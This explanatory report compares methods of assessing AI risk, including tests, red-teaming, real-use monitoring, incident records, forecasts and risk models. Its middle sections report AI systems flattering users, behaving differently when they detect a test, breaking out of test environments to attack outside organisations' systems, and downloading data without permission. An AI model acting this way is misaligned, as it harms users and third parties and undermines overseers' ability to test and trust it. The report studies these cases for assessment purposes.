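In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had plenty of test users but was measuring the wrong thing. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

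Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these testers' concerns and released the update.

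OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and two days of monitoring made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all three. More users would have made the misleading result look more certain. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, so the test partly measured what training had rewarded.

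OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional alpha phase for some releases, which should bring in more detailed comments. But the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and may include few of the lonely or unwell users for whom flattery is most dangerous.

### ARIA: three ways of testing one application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application at three levels to avoid relying on a single measure. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing to confirm what an application can do, red-teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use.

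*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. TV Spoilers tested whether an application could discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether it respected a user's dietary needs, as a substitute for risks from personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder tested whether it confidently gave false travel information.

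For model testing, NIST used fixed lists of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers planned a meal or a trip, chatted for as long as they liked and filled in a questionnaire. Annotators then assessed 508 conversations from the three levels of testing.

NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three applications, with 10 as the highest risk. Each column covers a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

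| | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score matches the highest of its scores at the three test levels, and a different level gives the highest score for each application. The TV application would have looked less risky without field testing, and the meal application would have looked much less risky without the fixed prompts, perhaps because few ordinary users ask for the awkward recipes on NIST's list.

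The TV application's field score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the testers' questionnaires. The testers' 5.00 came from answers that the application was unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. The risk score for revealing spoilers was zero. ARIA's scores measure whether an application is valid and reliable, so unhelpfulness counts, but the 4.29 is not a measure of how much the application revealed.

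The field tests were also not quite real use, and NIST calls the setting "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers had assigned tasks and reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they had cooked it and fallen ill. ARIA's pilot shows that the three levels can be combined and that they reveal different problems, but it does not measure harm in daily life.

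### Searching real conversations

After releasing a model, a company can look for problems in what users write. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it. AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

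Users have run into failures that a test designer might not have thought of. One user asked, ambiguously, for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows, without suggesting a backup, and the user lost everything. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work that it could not do between messages.

The reviewing models also detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions to look for them, which suggests that the method works. But it would be less suited to a failure like the one in April 2025, because a flattered user tends to be in a good mood. It can also overlook harm to other people. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate, since the reviewing model flagged the conversation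 only because the user seemed distressed.

"Twice as likely" also leaves the size of the problem open. The rates could be 2% and 1%, or 40% and 20%.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave better in a test than in real use. Real conversations have a great advantage over artificial tests because they give the model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Such suspicion undermined Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6.

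Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of real sessions but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will see violations in 0.2% of test sessions. If it detects all of them, testers will see none, however many sessions they run. The rule of three will then give a valid upper bound on the violation rate in tests, but that bound won't apply to real use.

Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that treats a test as a harmless exercise may do things it would not do otherwise. But models do not reliably distinguish exercises from real use, so they may act the same way in both. In 2026, several models treated the real internet as part of an exercise.

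### Tests that reached outsiders

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

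The company later found a fourth incident, from January. In a separate case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model, Claude Mythos 5, took a series of unauthorised actions.

At first Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's session with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

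Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since built imitations of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a replica of Mythos 5's incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

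Protecting outsiders during a test can make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Testers who want a realistic setting must now imitate the internet, and a model may detect the imitation. An open connection is more realistic, but it puts at risk people who, unlike participants in a drug trial, never agreed to take part. For tests of attack skills, isolation seems clearly the better choice, even if it makes them less realistic.

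### Incident reports as evidence

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving models. Forlini reports that it listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose those until months later. In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, although its written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong.

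All six reports that OpenAI published in September involved unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Not solved*, so these are mostly not cases of ChatGPT harming its users. The reports are good evidence of what such models can do, including some things that would have been hard to imagine in advance, but poor evidence of how often they happen. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so the number of reported cases may rise even if the models are improving.

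To turn a count into a rate, an assessor has to divide it by something, and the choice of denominator can change the answer enormously. Anthropic's two searches give three possibilities:

| Records counted | Number | Runs that reached outside systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search: runs that could have had internet access | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Second search: records with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
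| Second search: all records | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, though they describe nearly the same events. The 481 million records include a lot of work unrelated to cybersecurity. None of the three rates is the rate for ordinary use, in which few people ask a model to break into anything. Four of the runs attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so the numerator overstates the number of independent events.

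Public databases have similar problems. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm, files The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) under two incidents, the death of a 16-year-old and "large-scale mental health crises", so a single entry may cover one person or many. The OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, concerns a research study and reports no actual harm. A count of such entries mostly measures what journalists and researchers have written about.

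Many incidents never reach any list, because the victims don't notice them, don't connect them with AI or prefer to keep quiet. Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent lists. If one list has *a* cases, the other has *b*, and *c* cases are on both, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{c}$$

Suppose a company's automated search finds 30 incidents and users report 20, with six on both lists. The estimated total is then about 100 (30 × 20 ÷ 6). Together the lists contain 44 different incidents, so about 56 are missing. If both methods tend to pick up the same conspicuous cases, the true number missing is higher.

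Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because the company holds the records. The r/ChatGPT study was limited to public posts. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading unredacted transcripts, according to Globaia, whose website has a timeline of AI incidents. Anthropic has also given METR access to its transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. Such access makes the companies' accounts much more credible, but both companies granted it voluntarily.

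OpenAI describes the system in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* as voluntary. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers also keep information about incidents and give it to investigators on request. The information it discusses includes the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. Without this information, an investigator may be able to establish what an agent did but not why.

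Governments can hold back data too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an ARIA red-teaming exercise found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the study was still unpublished the following year.

### Harms that nobody should learn about from experience

Learning from real use makes sense when the first harms are small, visible and reversible. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days, but no one can withdraw an engineered virus once it is spreading. A single catastrophe of that kind would be unacceptable, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. It would take 3,000 years without such a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the yearly risk down to 1 in 1,000, even if AI stayed the same throughout.

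Assessors can still learn from near misses, provided that large failures resemble the smaller ones before them. People who have studied the 2026 incidents disagree about how close that resemblance is. Anthropic found that its models had kept to their assigned tasks, had not coordinated with one another and had not tried to hide what they did. It saw the incidents as a worse form of known faults, not a new kind of danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who read OpenAI's transcripts, thought the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In the passage that Globaia quotes, Cotra doubts that there will again be "such a clear warning shot before it's too late". If later agents learn to cover their tracks, the number of incident reports could fall while the danger grows.

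## The methods compared, and why they give different numbers for one risk

The table sets the four methods against the same criteria, with field tests split into controlled trials and monitoring in real use.

| | Horizon scan | Forecasting | Delphi study | Controlled trial | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What are assessors overlooking? | How likely is a stated outcome by a stated date? | What do specialists expect, and why? | How much does AI change what people can do? | What goes wrong for actual users? |
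| Output | A short list of issues | A probability or a range | A panel's estimates, reasons and disagreements | A measured effect with a margin of error | Incidents, rates and upper bounds |
| Time and cost | Months; £9,000 a year for the conservation scan | Weeks with people; weekly updates with AI models | Three to four months | Over a year and $1.9 million for the biology trial | Continuous; depends on company records |
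| Finds unknown risks | Well | Poorly | Only if the panel chooses the issues | Poorly | Well, once harm has begun |
| Can be proved wrong | For false alarms, hardly for misses | Yes for near-term events, no for distant ones | Seldom in practice | Yes, by repeating it | Yes for common harms |
| Typical bias | Favours novelty over size | Too slow on AI progress; unknown for catastrophes | Worried specialists; pressure to converge | Volunteers, safe stand-in tasks, old models | Counts what people notice and report |
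| Fitness for a technology with no history | Good but unproven | Good for near-term progress, doubtful for catastrophes | Useful where only specialists understand the question | Good, but results date quickly | Good for frequent, reversible harms |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Forecasting, for example, scores low on unknown risks. Writing a precise question can reveal one, but that happens before the forecasters see the question, and they mostly answer what the organisers thought to ask. The same applies to the 272-expert Delphi study, which started from a fixed list of 24 risks.

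Delphi estimates are seldom easy to score because of how organisers word their questions. An estimate with a clear outcome and date is as easy to score as any forecast. The 272 experts' five-year window closes in September 2030, and anyone could then count deaths and financial losses. But the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also counts a "global breakdown of truth and trust" as catastrophic, and people will probably still disagree about whether that has happened after the window closes.

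Forecasting and Delphi studies also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about biological risk, showed them new evidence and one another's forecasts, and surveyed them again three months later, which is close to a two-round Delphi study. Exchanging reasons usually helps, but with biological weapons it can be dangerous. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament kept questions about pathogens out of the main discussion because written reasons might have spread hazardous information. Participants gave only numbers, so nobody can examine the arguments behind them.

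A controlled trial can be used for a technology with no history because the comparison group supplies the baseline. Horizon scanning also needs no past record, which is why it is rated "good", but nobody has yet checked a horizon scan of AI against later events.

### AI help with a biological attack

The differences between the methods are easiest to see when they all address one risk. The risk here is that AI could help people make and release a dangerous virus.

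Teran's horizon scan of AI and the life sciences, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, draws on interviews and discussions with 21 experts. Teran expects automated laboratories to spread, and points out that a laboratory without staff has no trained scientist to recognise dangerous work. A trial of how well novices handle laboratory equipment would miss this risk, because the machines would do the handling. The experts disagreed about AI models that design genomes, which some found revolutionary and others underwhelming.

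The scan gives no probabilities. In *Risky Business*, Teran compares it to a weather forecast that risk assessments can build on, and plans a new scan every six months. Teran reports that by the second scan, in spring 2026, AI coding tools had made computational biology available to a much wider group of researchers.

Forecasters had little evidence to work from when they first tried to put a number on the risk. In December 2024, Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues judged in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. From that month until February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the results in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

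Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories, others from think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees probably took the danger seriously before the survey.

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what language models could do, framed as the results of tests in the first quarter of 2026. These are some of the experts' medians:

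| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters' answers were similar. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. Under these safeguards, AI companies keep their models' parameters private and stop users from tricking the models into ignoring their rules, and major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The AI companies' part is not fully in place, since anyone can download capable open-weight models. The 0.4% is therefore the experts' estimate of the risk with such measures in place, not of the present risk.

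Most experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* adds that AI had probably passed a second test, which used long written questions about biological threats.

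When the Institute surveyed its second panel, the 77 people mentioned above, o3 had already passed the test, yet their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. This was despite a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The second panel may have thought that a good test score is weak evidence about real attacks, or that the safeguards companies added in 2025 would work. The two panels may also simply have differed. Whatever the reason, people who say that a test result would multiply the risk by five do not necessarily raise their forecasts that much when it arrives.

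In the laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than those without it at the main sequence of tasks, and this result changed the forecasts slightly. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also gave forecasts for imagined results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

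So a fivefold improvement in novices' success would only roughly double the forecast. That makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. An attacker also has to want to cause an epidemic, avoid the police and produce something that spreads.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement within the panel. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the follow-up, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some of the narrowing may be due to conformity.

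The trial also gave a rare chance to check forecasts against a result. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 40% of novices would succeed with AI. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and about 5% succeeded. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people with the most laboratory experience give the most accurate probabilities.

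Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a different method, a risk model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance a year that such an attack causes an epidemic, rising to 1.0% if AI gives substantial help with both the laboratory work and the planning. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures are close to those from the expert survey, but Righetti co-authored that survey and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the review, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected teams.

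The Delphi figure is far higher. In the 272-expert study, the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was a 21.0% chance of catastrophe in five years. Monitoring adds almost no information. If the record shows no AI-assisted epidemic of this size in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 53%.

### Why published figures run from below 1% to above 20%

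The gap is just as wide for AI catastrophes in general. The figures in this table are medians, except the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

| Figure | Outcome | Period | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | LEAP experts |
| 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament |
| 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament |
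| 12% | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament |
| 20% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Worried group, adversarial collaboration |
| 21.0% | AI weapons or cyberattacks kill over a million people, cost $100 billion or do comparable harm | Five years to September 2030 | Delphi experts |

The estimates differ partly because they use different thresholds of harm. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance to extinction and 12% to the death of a tenth of humanity. In the adversarial collaboration, which brought worried people and sceptics together, the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance to an existential catastrophe and 1% to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group gave 20% and 32% for the same two outcomes.

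The time horizon matters too. If a forecast gives a probability *P* over *n* years, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly probability is

$$p = 1 - (1-P)^{1/n}$$

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this formula to forecasts from the tournament. A 3.65% chance over 77 years that humanity dies out or AI radically transforms society becomes about 0.05% a year.

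Constant risk over time is a poor assumption for AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. A constant yearly risk would imply about 0.22% by 2030, but they gave 0.01%. They evidently expected most of the danger to come later, so converting their long-term forecast into a yearly rate overstates the near-term risk they saw.

The estimates also differ in which causes they count. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill over a million people within ten years. Their base rate was four such pandemics in the previous century, which implies 33.5% per decade. The 22% forecast comes to about 2.5% a year, eight times the 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic, even though its death threshold is ten times as high. A "pandemic risk" quoted without its cause could be either number. The human-caused category is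 also broad, since in the Institute's second survey it covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI.

The choice of panel can change the estimate as much as the choice of outcome. The tournament's AI experts gave a probability of extinction from AI eight times as high as its superforecasters did. The AI experts may have known more, but they were also a less typical group. Among the tournament's experts in all fields, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a central concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

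An extreme case is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Attendees chose to come, and Soares co-wrote the book. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate. None of the self-described experts did, and 20% of them lowered it.

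The choice of average also changes the number. When researchers asked people working on AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, the mean answer was 23% and the median was 10%.

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. Members of the public in a survey linked to the 2022 tournament gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages, and the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. People who have never thought in numbers about extinction seem to pick a figure that looks reasonable on whatever scale they are given. Nobody has shown a comparably large effect among experts, but a smaller one remains possible.

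### Converting two of the figures

The Delphi study's figure of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is 70 times the expert survey's 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic. Arithmetic removes some of that difference.

The 0.3% figure covers one year and the 21.0% figure covers five. If the yearly risk is constant, 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years (1 − 0.997⁵).

The two panels also assumed different AI capabilities. The Delphi experts answered in autumn 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, so the survey's conditional forecast of 1.5% a year, or about 7.3% over five years, is arguably the fairer comparison.

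The Delphi figure of 21.0% is a mean, while the survey's figure is a median. The Delphi panel's median could be much lower. If the ratio of median to mean were the same as in the survey of AI safety and governance researchers (10 to 23), the panel's median would be about 9%. This is a guess about how the panel's answers were distributed, and the real median could be higher or lower.

| Conversion | Expert survey | Delphi study | Ratio |
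|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.3% | 21.0% | 70 |
| Both over five years | 1.5% | 21.0% | 14 |
| AI has matched the virologists | 7.3% | 21.0% | 3 |
| Delphi mean turned into a rough median | 7.3% | 9% | About 1.25 |

Even in the last row, where the two groups appear to agree, they were estimating different things. The Delphi category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The epidemic survey leaves these out but includes epidemics in which AI plays no role.

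The thresholds also differ. The Delphi scale requires a million deaths, while the survey requires 100,000, which should make the Delphi figure lower. But MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Righetti treats $100 billion as equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, which is about an eighth of the survey's death threshold.

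Much of the apparent conflict between LEAP and the Delphi study may come from different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, close to the Delphi study's 21.0%. The LEAP experts' figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.3%.

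Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. But they acknowledge that forecasting tournaments gave estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because the tournaments set a much higher threshold for the number of deaths.

A gap of 14 remains after the one conversion that needs only arithmetic. Accepting the conditional forecast reduces it to three. Nobody can say how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the outcomes, the averaging or the people, because nobody has put the same question to both panels. Doing so would take little work. Each panel could estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills more than 100,000 people by a fixed date, and the organisers could publish every answer along with the mean and the median.

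### Should such numbers guide policy?

Some people think the original numbers are worthless, and better conversions would not satisfy them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for that view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that forecasting existential risk is a legitimate academic activity and may help private organisations, but they object to governments relying on it.

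They first consider how a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

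Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is little evidence that they don't exaggerate the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To have a 95% chance of telling them apart, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

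Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such events, about 1,400 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. But nobody has 1,400 independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the conclusion still holds, even though the figure of a trillion is misleading.

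They also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and there is little evidence to correct them if they are wrong. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, which encourages unsure forecasters to err upwards.

This last point is less convincing. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%, which is the number a government would want when weighing expected losses.

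Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy as well as statistics. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models would burden identifiable people and companies, who are entitled to a stronger reason than "experts said 10%". This objection would be fair even if the experts were right.

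Forecasters have answered that nobody can avoid making such judgements. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" also implies a probability, but a vague one, and people interpret such words very differently. Numbers at least show how much two people disagree, but they can still be misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a 15% probability of AI doom as techno-optimistic.

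Another reply is that changes in a forecast can be useful even when its level is doubtful. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after commentators had published confident articles on both sides. This is a good example of a crowd learning from news, but troops were visibly massing and the question was due to resolve within about a year. People forecasting AI extinction have no warning sign that clear and no question that resolves that soon.

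Uncertainty is also a problem for those who oppose restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. The objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of it by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle, and people who fear a catastrophe may place the burden elsewhere.

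The case against the numbers is stronger for some forecasts than for others. An estimate of the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 rests almost entirely on judgement. The epidemic forecasts rest on judgement too, but there are data on parts of the problem, from past attacks, natural outbreaks and now a laboratory trial. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these can eventually be checked against what happened.

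It also depends on how a government uses a number. The critics are right to reject direct comparisons with safety thresholds, such as the one MIT's Sloan business school makes using the Delphi results.

Comparing two answers from the same panel is safer. The biology experts' forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards, or to about a third. That ratio would be the same if every forecast were ten times too high, but the absolute benefit would be smaller. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year if the forecasts are right and 85 if they are ten times too high. Screening DNA orders might be worth its cost in both cases. Forbidding open-weight models would cost much more, so whether it is worthwhile could depend on which figure is right.

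## Combining the outputs in one risk estimate

None of the four methods can produce a full risk estimate alone, because each covers only some of the steps from an AI capability to a harm. Assessors therefore combine the methods' results in a risk model, a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm with an estimate for each step.

Analysts usually start with a horizon scan, which supplies scenarios such as criminals using AI to hold small firms' data to ransom. They break each scenario into steps. Trials, incident records and test scores provide evidence on some steps, and a Delphi panel estimates the rest. A computer simulation carries the uncertainty about every step through to the overall risk estimate. Later forecasts and incidents show which estimates need to change.

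### A risk model with three inputs

Suppose a country wants to know what ransomware costs its small firms each year. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.) The simplest risk model multiplies three inputs:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

Here it is with invented numbers:

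| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $30 million | × 3 |

AI triples the expected loss, although no single input doubles. A controlled trial that measured only the chance of success would have shown a 60% increase and missed most of the increase in expected loss.

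Real assessors would know these inputs only roughly. Suppose they are 90% sure of the following ranges for the world with AI:

| | Middle estimate | 90% range | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,500 | 750 to 3,000 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 8% | 2% to 32% | 67% |
| Loss per successful attack | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 | 17% |
| Expected yearly loss | $30 million | $5.5 million to $164 million | |

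The range in the last row covers the middle 90% of results from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the multiplication thousands of times with random values for the inputs.

In this example a formula gives the same answer, because the inputs are independent and follow log-normal distributions, in which doubling is as likely as halving. If an input's range runs from the middle estimate divided by *f* to the middle estimate multiplied by *f*, the corresponding factor *F* for the total is

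$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + (\ln f_3)^2}$$

With factors of 2, 4 and 2, *F* is about 5.5. Independent inputs are seldom all extreme at once, so the range from the product of the three lowest values ($1.9 million) to the product of the three highest ($480 million) would be too wide.

The mean of the simulated results is $51 million, well above the middle estimate of $30 million. The mean is the figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard.

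The chance of success contributes two-thirds of the spread, so it is the input most worth studying. Suppose a trial finds that attackers with AI break into 6% of practice networks. The assessors think real defenders would stop some of these attacks, so they treat the trial as evidence for a success rate of 4%, with a 90% range of 2% to 8%. They can then combine this with their earlier estimate of 8%, weighting each by 1/(ln *f*)². The trial gets four times the weight of the earlier estimate because its range is narrower. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives a new estimate of 4.6%, with a range of 2.5% to 8.5%.

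| Expected yearly loss | Middle estimate | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | $30 million | $51 million | $5.5 million to $164 million |
| After the trial | $17 million | $22 million | $5.4 million to $55 million |

The trial hardly changes the lower end of the range but cuts the upper end by two-thirds. Attempts and losses now each contribute 36% of the spread, and the chance of success contributes 29%. A second trial of the same kind would therefore narrow the range less than better records of attempts or losses would.

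This update is valid only if the assessors had not seen the trial when they made their earlier estimate. Otherwise they would count the same evidence twice, and the range would be too narrow.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, published a method that applies this arithmetic to many more inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps.

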